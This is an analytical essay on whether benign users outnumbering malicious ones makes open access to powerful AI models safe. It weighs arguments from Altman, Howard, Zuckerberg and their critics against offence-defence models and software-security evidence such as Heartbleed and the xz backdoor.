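# Does outnumbering malicious users protect against the misuse of AI?

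## What is claimed when people say benign users outnumber malicious ones?

The claim that benign users outnumber malicious ones is used to argue that wide access to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is safer than it looks, and perhaps safer than any attempt to restrict it. The reasoning is that almost everyone who uses a new tool means no harm. If everyone had the tool, the many would use it partly to protect themselves and each other, and their efforts would outweigh those of the few who want to hurt people.

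The argument matters most for models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts. Supporters and critics of open weights agree that a company loses this control once it publishes the weights, and that it cannot take them back.

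A benign user is someone who uses a technology without intending harm. A defender is someone whose work finds, fixes, blocks or treats a harm, such as a programmer who repairs a flaw, a fraud investigator at a bank or a vaccine researcher. Most benign users, such as people who ask a chatbot for recipes, are not defenders. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it, and both attackers and defenders can get it. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards defenders as one that makes attacks costlier or less consequential.

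Proponents take much of the argument from computer security. In that field, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, an exploit is the code that uses it, and a patch is the change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists, when the software's makers have had zero days to fix it.

### The argument from 2015 to 2026

People who build AI have made the argument since at least December 2015, when OpenAI launched as a non-profit that promised to share its work. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good, that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the exchange in *Should AI Be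 Open?* (2015) and objected that, with the designs public, the most careless person in the world sets the pace, however many careful people there are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he now calls himself neutral and explains that his old objection wrongly assumed anyone with a published model could build its successor.

The AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard gave a much fuller statement in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), which argues against proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He first argues that restriction would keep the full models from ordinary people and leave them with the rich and the unscrupulous, because people can steal the weights or obtain them through bribery and blackmail, and a large company could train its own model for about $100 million. He then writes that "Most people will use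 these models to create, and to protect", and asks what could be safer than having society's whole range of expertise looking for threats with AI's help. He cites cyber-security as a field where broad participation has already worked, but warns that open source does not solve every problem.

Howard's argument needs both of its claims. The claim about numbers alone is open to the objection that a few attackers with powerful tools can do a great deal of damage. But if attackers will get the tools despite a restriction, the restriction mostly changes how many defenders have them. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it depends on the assumption that restrictions won't keep the tools from attackers.

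By 2026 the argument had corporate backing. On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to head off American restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories admit "real and distinct risks", but argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to the threat, and that open models allow people to find and fix vulnerabilities "across many teams". They add that closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and outsiders may be unable to see when they fail.

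Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later. He agreed with much of the letter and denied wanting a ban on open weights, but he rejected the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The opposite seemed to him at least as likely, and he wanted tests before release to settle the question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is less tentative: it lists better collective defence among the usual justifications for open-weight release, and holds that such models favour attackers. (There is money on both sides. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or services to people who run open ones.)

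### Zuckerberg's thought experiment

The most ambitious version of this claim is in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026. He wants everyone to have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, and treats a balance of power between its many users as the foundation of safety.

Zuckerberg asks the reader to imagine that only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity. That person could probably break into almost any system, and the world would be much less secure. But if everyone had one, he writes, "all of our technical systems would become more secure than today", because the same AI would help to harden and update every system. He makes a similar argument about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone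 had one, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money behind it.

The two cases are only loosely parallel. A lawsuit has two sides and a judge, and if both sides have equally good lawyers, it makes no difference how many honest people live in the country. Computer security has no judge, and nobody matches each attacker with a defender. One attacker can try thousands of systems and needs only one whose owner has not updated it. Hardening and updating systems is what protects people in Zuckerberg's second case, so his conclusion holds if somebody does that work on each system before an attacker reaches it.

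Zuckerberg seems to see the point about timing. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies give the government models that are still in training, along with engineers, so that it can find and patch weaknesses in critical systems early. This would give a fairly small group of defenders a head start. The thought experiment compares one owner with universal ownership and leaves out arrangements like this one, in which some people get the tool before others.

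### Does biology break the rule?

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons, because history offers few precedents for judging the risk. He does not describe a scenario in which everyone has access to the technology. He notes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, society should adjust. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to limit the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants governments to speed up the development and approval of new treatments. Howard made a similar argument in 2023. If a benchtop DNA printer could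 produce a dangerous pathogen, he would harden the printers, which he called a big job but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe, a senior fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, compares the argument to the American slogan about good guys with guns, extended to 8.3 billion people and very big guns. Strategists made careers out of stabilising a nuclear stand-off between two main players, and he doubts that billions of players would find a stable balance easily, or without a period of carnage first. He also finds the exception telling. "If the most dangerous use needs a carve-out", he writes, the strategy cannot be very reliable for more immediate risks such as cyberattacks.

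Zuckerberg himself writes that strategies vary with the threat, but that they all involve society keeping its defenders stronger than the people they hold in check. For example, people lock their doors against burglars and wash their hands against infection, and locks are still useful even though they don't stop viruses. Wroe's inference from biology to software therefore fails as it stands, because the rule could hold for only one of them.

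This reply means, though, that anyone who relies on the benign majority in software has to show how software differs from dangerous materials. Controls on those materials work by restricting a limited number of suppliers, and they would work about as well if benign users were scarce. Where society needs such controls, the benign majority doesn't protect it, or doesn't protect it enough.

Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that a plan to adjust once harmful examples appear is fine if the first examples are small. He finds no account in Zuckerberg's essay of a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, offers a partial answer. He says AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so an early AI-assisted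 anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and ban everything. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no such warning might come in the interval. Even if one does, his answer depends on a government ban, which the argument from numbers was meant to make unnecessary.

### More users, more defenders, more resources

People conflate three claims: that benign users outnumber malicious ones, that defenders outnumber attackers, and that defenders have more resources than attackers.

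Hardly anyone disputes that benign users are the majority. Wroe himself writes of a law-abiding majority and a malicious minority. But this does not guarantee that defenders outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people use a model and 1,000 of them are malicious, so benign users outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one. Defenders outnumber attackers only if more than one benign user in 999 does protective work. If one in 2,000 does, there are about 500 defenders against 1,000 attackers. Howard's sentence about people who "create" and "protect" does not specify how many do each.

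A side's resources are separate from its size. Those 500 defenders might work for banks and software companies with much larger budgets than the attackers have, which could make the smaller side the stronger one. Zuckerberg relies on resources at least as much as on the number of people. In an earlier manifesto, which TIME covered in July 2024, he argued that openness reduces unintentional harms because more people can inspect the system, but for deliberate misuse he relied on governments and institutions with more computing power. That distinction bears on Wroe's complaint that open-source software is a poor precedent, because a crowd that tinkers with a model may remove its bugs but a malicious user can remove its safeguards. Zuckerberg had already accepted in 2024 that unintentional harms and deliberate misuse need different answers.

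### Five steps from numbers to safety

Even if all three claims are true, people become safer only when the defenders' advantage turns into protection, which requires five things to happen.

1. Some benign users work on defence.
2. They find the weakness that an attacker would use.
3. A remedy exists.
4. The remedy reaches the people at risk.
5. It arrives before the attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made a very similar list earlier, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether publishing AI research that others could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. For defenders, they considered how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult it is to spread.

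Software vulnerabilities do well on these questions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Other fields do worse. Some viruses fail at the third step, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which nobody had a vaccine. Mechanical locks fail at the fourth. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. They also describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained, and not something many would want to change.

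Critics of open weights also stress timing, which is not a separate item on the list. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that a virus can spread and kill in days while a treatment can take years to deploy. Amodei makes the same comparison and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid vaccines, as an example of how long defence takes even when it goes well.

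More people clearly help with the first two steps, and may help with the third if there is a remedy to discover. The fourth is more difficult, because each additional benign user of a vulnerable product is another person the remedy has to reach. Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. If each of the five steps had a 90% chance of success, given success at the earlier steps, all five would succeed about 59% of the time. If the fourth step's chance fell to 10%, the overall chance would fall to about 7%. Even if unlimited defenders made the first two steps certain, it would rise only to about 8%.

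The same release also helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest gains to go to people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. This applies to defenders as well as attackers. It also limits which attackers Howard's "anyway" covers, since a state intelligence service may well get hold of a capable model whatever the law says, but a lone fraudster may not.

The next sections cover whether the five steps hold for software flaws, spam, fraud and pathogen research, where a benign majority has contended with a few malicious people for decades, and then what AI changes.

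## When should adding defenders reduce harm in theory?

Numbers count for most in a gun battle. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when two armies shoot at each other from a distance and any soldier can hit any soldier on the other side. Each army loses people at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, and c and k measure how deadly each Red and each Blue soldier is, then

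dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −kB

With equal weapons (c = k), B² − R² stays constant during the fight. So 1,000 Blues can wipe out 500 Reds and still have √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers, a loss of about 134. The larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, but only in proportion to the quality of its weapons. An army outnumbered ten to one needs weapons 100 times as effective to match its enemy.

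If misuse worked like this, there would be little to worry about, because benign users who outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one would be almost a million times as strong, even if every malicious user had equally good tools.

The law assumes that every defender can engage every attacker, which is false for misuse. Lanchester contrasted gunfire with sword fighting, where each man can fight only one opponent at a time. In a sword fight, 1,000 men who meet 500 equally good ones lose about as many as they kill. Outnumbering attackers helps even less against misuse, because the attacker picks the target and the moment, and usually stays hidden. A hospital's small IT team may face an intruder alone while millions of benign users elsewhere never learn of the attack. Most defensive work also leaves the number of attackers unchanged. After a patch closes one way in, the attacker can look for another.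 Police do remove attackers, but they have to identify and reach them first.

The law is unreliable even for some kinds of war. In the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price used data from several air campaigns to show that air combat does not follow the law and instead has a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence.

### How people's efforts combine

Defenders who never meet an attacker can still protect people, and the effect of adding more of them depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good (something that benefits people whether or not they helped provide it) is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, and under the best-shot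 rule the largest does.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's walls. He calls the ordinary sum "total effort", which matters if the city has a single wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest part, the city's safety depends on its weakest link. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, which is the best-shot case.

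Adding defenders can help a great deal in the "best shot" case, where protection depends on the single most successful effort. Suppose 100 teams are looking for a vaccine and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. With ten teams, it would be only 40%. This calculation assumes that the teams' chances are independent. If there is a 20% chance that no vaccine is possible, no number of teams can raise the overall chance of success above 80%. The same calculation applies to attackers. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of building a weapon, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

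Under the weakest-link rule, adding defenders makes a failure more likely. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each has a 99% chance of having received a patch. On average, ten computers lack the patch, and the chance that all of them have it is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. To get even odds of complete coverage, the company would have to raise the chance for each computer to 99.93%, and each computer it added would raise that requirement. The rule can also apply to self-restraint. When any one of many well-meaning people can release something dangerous, adding people makes a release more likely, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

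How much those ten computers matter depends on whether the harm can spread. If an intruder can use one of them to reach the rest of the company's network, the patch has failed. But if each break-in hurts only that computer's owner, the patch has protected 99% of the owners, and total effort is a better description. People can therefore look at the same patching figures and disagree about whether defenders are winning.

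Writers on cybersecurity often say that defenders have a weakest-link problem. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains, defenders have to find and fix every flaw because an attacker can use any that remains. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives defenders an opportunity to detect it. Defenders need to catch the intruder only once. If an intruder has an 80% chance of getting through each of five steps unnoticed, the chance of getting through all five is about 33%. A company that watches its network closely can therefore survive flaws it does not know about.

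### Why more volunteers may not mean more protection

These calculations assume that each newcomer does a fixed amount of defensive work. But people who can choose how much to do may do less when others are already working, which economists call free riding.

In Varian's model, everyone benefits if the system works, but effort is a burden to the person who makes it. Each person therefore stops when the burden of a little more effort would outweigh their own benefit from it, without counting the benefit to others.

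As an invented example, suppose that a unit of effort costs 1, that a working system is worth 10 to each person, and that total effort x makes the system work with probability 1 − e^(−x). One person acting alone would add effort until the system was 90% reliable. If 99 identical people joined, it would still be only 90% reliable, because beyond that point nobody gains by adding more effort. If all 100 agreed to do what was best for the group, they would raise reliability to 99.9%. Varian proves more generally that, when people are identical, the best total effort for the group rises with its size, but the total effort its members choose does not.

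Real people differ, and this makes his results less bleak. In the total-effort case, the person who benefits most from protection per unit of cost provides all of it, and everyone else free rides. Adding people therefore helps if a newcomer has more at stake, or lower costs, than anybody already there. A software company whose customers would leave after a break-in might be such a newcomer. Adding a million users with little at stake would not change reliability. In the weakest-link case, the person who benefits least per unit of cost determines the outcome, so a larger and more varied group tends to be less safe.

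Free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule, where large numbers otherwise do the most damage. People who shirk under this rule lower their own protection, and no one else can make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, people are tempted to leave the job to somebody else, since only the best effort counts. Hirshleifer concluded that effort falls short by much less under weakest link than when everyone's efforts are simply added up, and by more under best shot. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in the laboratory, and their results strongly supported it.

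Free riding can make a larger group do worse than a smaller one. Organisations often assign two or more people to a critical task that any of them could do alone. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that adding such backups can make a system less reliable.

The 100 vaccine teams may still do defensive work, because governments and companies can pay them for it, and many defenders' salaries depend on it. The law can also give defenders an incentive. Varian finds that in the total-effort case, a fine should fall on whoever can prevent failures most cheaply, and should equal the costs that a failure imposes on others. In the weakest-link case, he recommends a standard of care for everyone, with liability for those who fall short. Somebody has to set up these incentives, and a large population of benign users does not create them automatically.

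Varian also briefly adds an attacker to the model. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it would gain by winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. For example, if effort costs each side 1 and the defender stands to gain 10, an attacker who could gain 5 gives up, but one who could gain 20 does not. The outcome does not depend on the number of people on each side. A tool that halved the cost of effort for both sides would not change who gives up, but one that lowered only the attacker's cost could.

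### A race for one flaw

None of these models includes time, a factor that critics of open weights stress. The following simple illustration uses invented numbers, not published estimates. A program has one serious flaw that nobody has found. Defenders as a group find it at a rate of d per day, and attackers at a rate of a per day. (At a rate of 0.01 per day, the average wait is 100 days.) Once defenders find the flaw, protecting the people at risk takes L days. This delay, the fix lag, includes writing the patch and getting it onto people's computers.

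The attackers lose only if two things happen. Defenders must find the flaw first, which has probability d/(d + a). Attackers must then fail to find it during the following L days, which has probability e^(−aL). The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix arrives is therefore

1 − e^(−aL) × d/(d + a)

If everyone is equally good at searching, d/a is the number of defenders per attacker. With a at 0.01 a day, the formula gives these chances that the attackers win:

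| Defenders per attacker | Fix lag of 60 days | Fix lag of 6 days | No fix lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 53% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 100 | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 6% | 0.1% |

With a 60-day lag between finding a flaw and fixing it, going from equal numbers to ten defenders per attacker substantially reduces the attackers' chance of finding the flaw before it is fixed. Going from ten to 1,000 reduces that chance by only five percentage points. Even infinitely many defenders could not get it below 45%, because they would find the flaw at once and the attackers would still have 60 days to find it too. Cutting the lag to 6 days with ten defenders per attacker lowers the chance to 14%. When fixes are immediate, each tenfold increase in defenders cuts the risk by nearly a factor of ten once defenders far outnumber attackers.

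The attackers' chance also depends on the number of users, not just the ratio of defenders to attackers. Suppose the number of users doubles and the share who are malicious stays the same. There are still ten defenders per attacker, but both groups now search twice as fast. With a 60-day fix lag, the attackers' chance rises from 50% to 73%, the same as with half as many attackers and only one defender for each. Defenders would have to halve the lag to bring it back to 50%. Widening access to a tool can therefore raise the attackers' chance even if almost everyone who gets it is benign.

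The formula depends on some generous assumptions, including that search is random. This would mean that someone who has looked for a year is no closer to finding the flaw than someone who started today. In reality, some flaws are easier to find than others, and both sides find the same ones easy. Finding an easy flaw first therefore helps defenders less, because attackers are likely to find it during the lag anyway.

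It also treats everyone as equally skilled. If each attacker searches as well as ten defenders, outnumbering attackers ten to one only makes the two sides even. Defenders can also have the advantage, because a software maker's own engineers have the source code, and one of them may search as well as many outsiders.

Finally, it treats the searches as independent. Ten defenders who run the same tool on the same code may find little more than one would, so d can grow much more slowly than the number of people. Attackers also learn from defenders, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. The attackers' rate may therefore jump while users are still installing the fix. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, mention a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents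 broke into the first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

A real program also has more than one flaw. At ten to one with a six-day lag, the attackers' chance for each flaw is 14%, but with 20 such flaws their chance of getting at least one in time is about 96%. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and some attackers will never use what they find. How serious the risk is depends on the real values of a and L. The first can be estimated from how often a second party independently finds the same flaw (rediscovery), and the second from records of how long fixes take.

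### What happens when both sides grow?

In the race above, the fix lag stays the same however busy the defenders are. Cosandal and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, new flaws keep appearing, defenders and attackers search for them at random, and each flaw that defenders find joins a queue for patching. Defenders still find a given flaw first with probability d/(d + a), but the lag depends on how much spare capacity the patch writers have.

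Patching delays grow sharply when new flaws appear almost as fast as a team can patch them. If a team can patch ten flaws a month and eight new ones appear, the average lag in this model is half a month. If 9.5 appear, it is two months. Cosandal and colleagues also ask how defenders should divide a fixed total speed between finding flaws and patching them. The best division makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. So adding searchers is a poor use of resources if the patching team is already behind.

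Cosandal and colleagues also let each attacker who works on a flaw attract others. In this version, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth is slower than both discovery and the spare patching capacity. In a numerical example, they multiply the AI capabilities of attackers and defenders by the same factor, and the defenders end up worse off because the growth in attackers overtakes discovery, even though patching keeps pace. The average can become infinite because the model puts no limit on the number of attackers, so a few very long-lived flaws can raise it without limit. This cannot happen in another version they study, where attackers gradually lose interest. The more modest conclusion, that equal acceleration can leave defenders worse off, does not require an infinite number of attackers.

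An older analysis is more hopeful about the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more and the ratio between them stays the same. In their model of zero-days, a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attackers get a usable zero-day whenever they find a flaw that the defenders have missed. If attackers make A units of effort and defenders D, neither more than N, the expected number of zero-days is

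A × (N − D)/N

If a system has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find ten, the attackers can expect nine zero-days, since the two sides will mostly have found different flaws. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, there are none. More effort therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. A ten-to-one advantage for defenders reduces the expected number of zero-days but doesn't change the pattern. When defenders find ten flaws and attackers find one, the expected number is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 when they find 50 and five, before starting to fall.

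Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good if the enemy can walk around it, so paying for the other half more than doubles its value. They give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- Full coverage of a weak point stops attacks there.
- Defenders who invest enough can cover every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, attackers can find gaps.
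- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and there is one interceptor per missile. If ten missiles are fired at a ship, two get through on average, and if 100 are fired, 20 do. Defenders could prevent this increase only by surrounding the ship with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way long before there were enough to form one. Adding missiles and interceptors in equal numbers therefore keeps helping the attackers, however large both sides get.

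For software, the first condition depends on the lag between finding a flaw and fixing it. The zero-day model assumes that defenders patch flaws as soon as they find them, but in practice they can find flaws without fixing them. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted but patched only 61%, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The second condition is also harder to meet if new flaws keep appearing, a possibility that Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out of the basic model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give people more products to defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help them design products with fewer flaws.

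One of the model's oversimplifications is that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides used similar AI tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would help the defenders. In the extreme case where each side finds the same 50 out of 100, the attackers get no zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this possibility and call the short-run effect of automated search ambiguous. In the long run, they think defenders would clearly gain if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

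This is probably the best theoretical support for giving everyone powerful tools, at least for software. But the outcome in the model depends on effort, and a company that runs 10,000 copies of an AI system can put in a lot of effort with few people. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave phishing and attacks with pathogens for future work. Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) may be closer to the missile case than to software, since each message has some chance of fooling its reader and there is no finite list of vulnerabilities to fix.

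### Does a remedy exist, and can it spread?

A closer look at Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps in comparing software with other fields. They wrote it for published research, but their questions apply fairly well to a published model.

The first question Shevlane and Dafoe ask about attackers is whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. The same objection applies to a company that justifies publishing a model's weights by saying that a competitor is about to do so.

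Next they ask whether attackers would read and understand the knowledge, and whether attackers would also need money, equipment and further skills to use it. A paper that describes an idea helps people who could almost have thought of it themselves. Finished code helps people with far less skill, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detection system may show them how to avoid it.

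Defenders, too, might have had the knowledge already. A warning helps them little when there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology and everybody knows it. It helps much more when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication reveals one of them. Defenders also have to be able to use what they get, so equal access can still lead to unequal use. Bengio and colleagues write that operators in critical sectors currently find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, while attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails.

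The factor in the framework that most directly involves numbers is how many more people will work on a solution. Whether their work can succeed depends on the solution itself and how it spreads.

A superficial change may be enough to remove a weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. If no one can remove it, detecting attacks might still help, provided that detection is enough to stop or deter them. Some attacks overwhelm any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better at protecting their own, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a bunker. More readers on both sides would not have changed this. Shevlane and Dafoe do note that nuclear weapons can deter an attack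 through the threat of retaliation. Drones are a less extreme case. A drone can reach many points on an oil facility by many routes, so the facility's operators cannot simply block its path, and in 2020 there was no cheap and effective defence.

A solution spreads most easily when one organisation can apply it for everyone. For example, a website can change its own code and protect all its visitors at once. Other solutions require many people to act, and people are more willing to accept a software update than to change how they deal with each other.

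Because software patches work well and spread easily, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing flaws often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

But Shevlane and Dafoe argue against applying this conclusion to AI. In 2019 and 2020, researchers who published text-generating models often borrowed arguments from computer security to defend the decision, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI automates things that normally require human intelligence, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, as the faked chief executive's voice did, which a software patch can't fix. Advising people to be less trusting can also do harm, because they may stop believing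 true information.

Defenders might be able to use AI to detect AI-generated fakes, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties. First, attackers can use a detector to improve their attacks. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news for research, found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. Second, a detector that works may still be impractical. Catching fake voices on the telephone might require someone to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about real people.

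Publishing a discovery also helps defenders little if the defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, Shevlane and Dafoe argue, because those companies were the most likely to make the discovery anyway. But it may greatly help attackers who have less talent and computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

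Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about the kind of weakness that AI exploits, and in 2020 the obvious examples were fake text and fake voices. AI systems now also find software flaws, which programmers can patch. Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's own questions, that ability belongs with computer security, where more defenders can do more good. But a general-purpose model may be able to both find software flaws and fake voices, and a developer who publishes its weights gives people both abilities.

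## Do more people looking for software flaws find them before attackers do?

In the 1990s, the software developer Eric Raymond made a similar argument from numbers to defend open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that a bug that baffles one programmer will be obvious to somebody if enough people look. He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

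His claim covers bugs of every kind, and most bugs are easy to notice because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer and users complain. A vulnerability may never bother anyone who uses the program as intended, so somebody has to look for it.

### Are the eyeballs looking?

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption code that a large share of websites used to protect passwords and card numbers. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. The code was public, but the flaw stayed in it for years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other in 2014.

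Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, later asked why such damaging flaws kept appearing in open-source code if Linus's law was true. His answer, in Internet News' *Linus’ Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015), was that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". After people started looking, OpenSSL's developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, when they were making three times as many changes a month as before. Heartbleed is therefore evidence against the idea that software with many users will have many people searching it for flaws, but its aftermath is good evidence that searching finds them.

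Few people look for flaws, even in famous programs. A large part of the internet runs on Mozilla's programs, the Apache web server, the PHP programming language and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), but public records credit only 2,193 people and organisations with finding 4,756 flaws in them.

Users sometimes find flaws they weren't looking for. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine over the network took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, and found a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its author take over affected machines. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after doing useful work on the project for more than two years, during which the volunteer who ran xz had given Jia Tan shared control. Freund reported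 the backdoor about five weeks after the first tampered release, before it had reached most ordinary servers.

The discovery of the xz backdoor is about the best example in software of numbers helping defenders. Freund was a benign user with unusual skill and patience, and each extra person who tries new software makes it more likely that someone like him notices something odd. Finding the backdoor was a best-shot problem, so one finder was enough. Because the code was open, he could also trace the fault himself. But he would probably have missed a backdoor that didn't slow anything down, and the same openness had let the attacker join the project. A stranger could gain control of xz partly because hardly anyone else was working on it.

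### Do more searchers find more flaws?

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law, and the possibility that too many developers make code less secure, on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They compared the known vulnerabilities in each file with records of who had changed it. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

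These people wrote code, though, whereas Raymond's claim is about people who read it. Anyone who changes a file can add a flaw to it. The busiest files may also be the most complicated, or the ones that searchers examine most closely, and either would produce the same pattern. The result is a reason not to count every contributor to a project as a defender, but it doesn't refute Linus's law.

Another test is whether reports of old flaws become rarer over time, as they should if searchers are using up the supply. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for this in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They took the version released in May 1998 and followed it through 14 later versions, dating each flaw by when the faulty code first appeared. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 62% of them were already in the 1998 version.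 Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found by the end, and that the average wait for the next one had grown from about 20 days to 42.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily better than older code.

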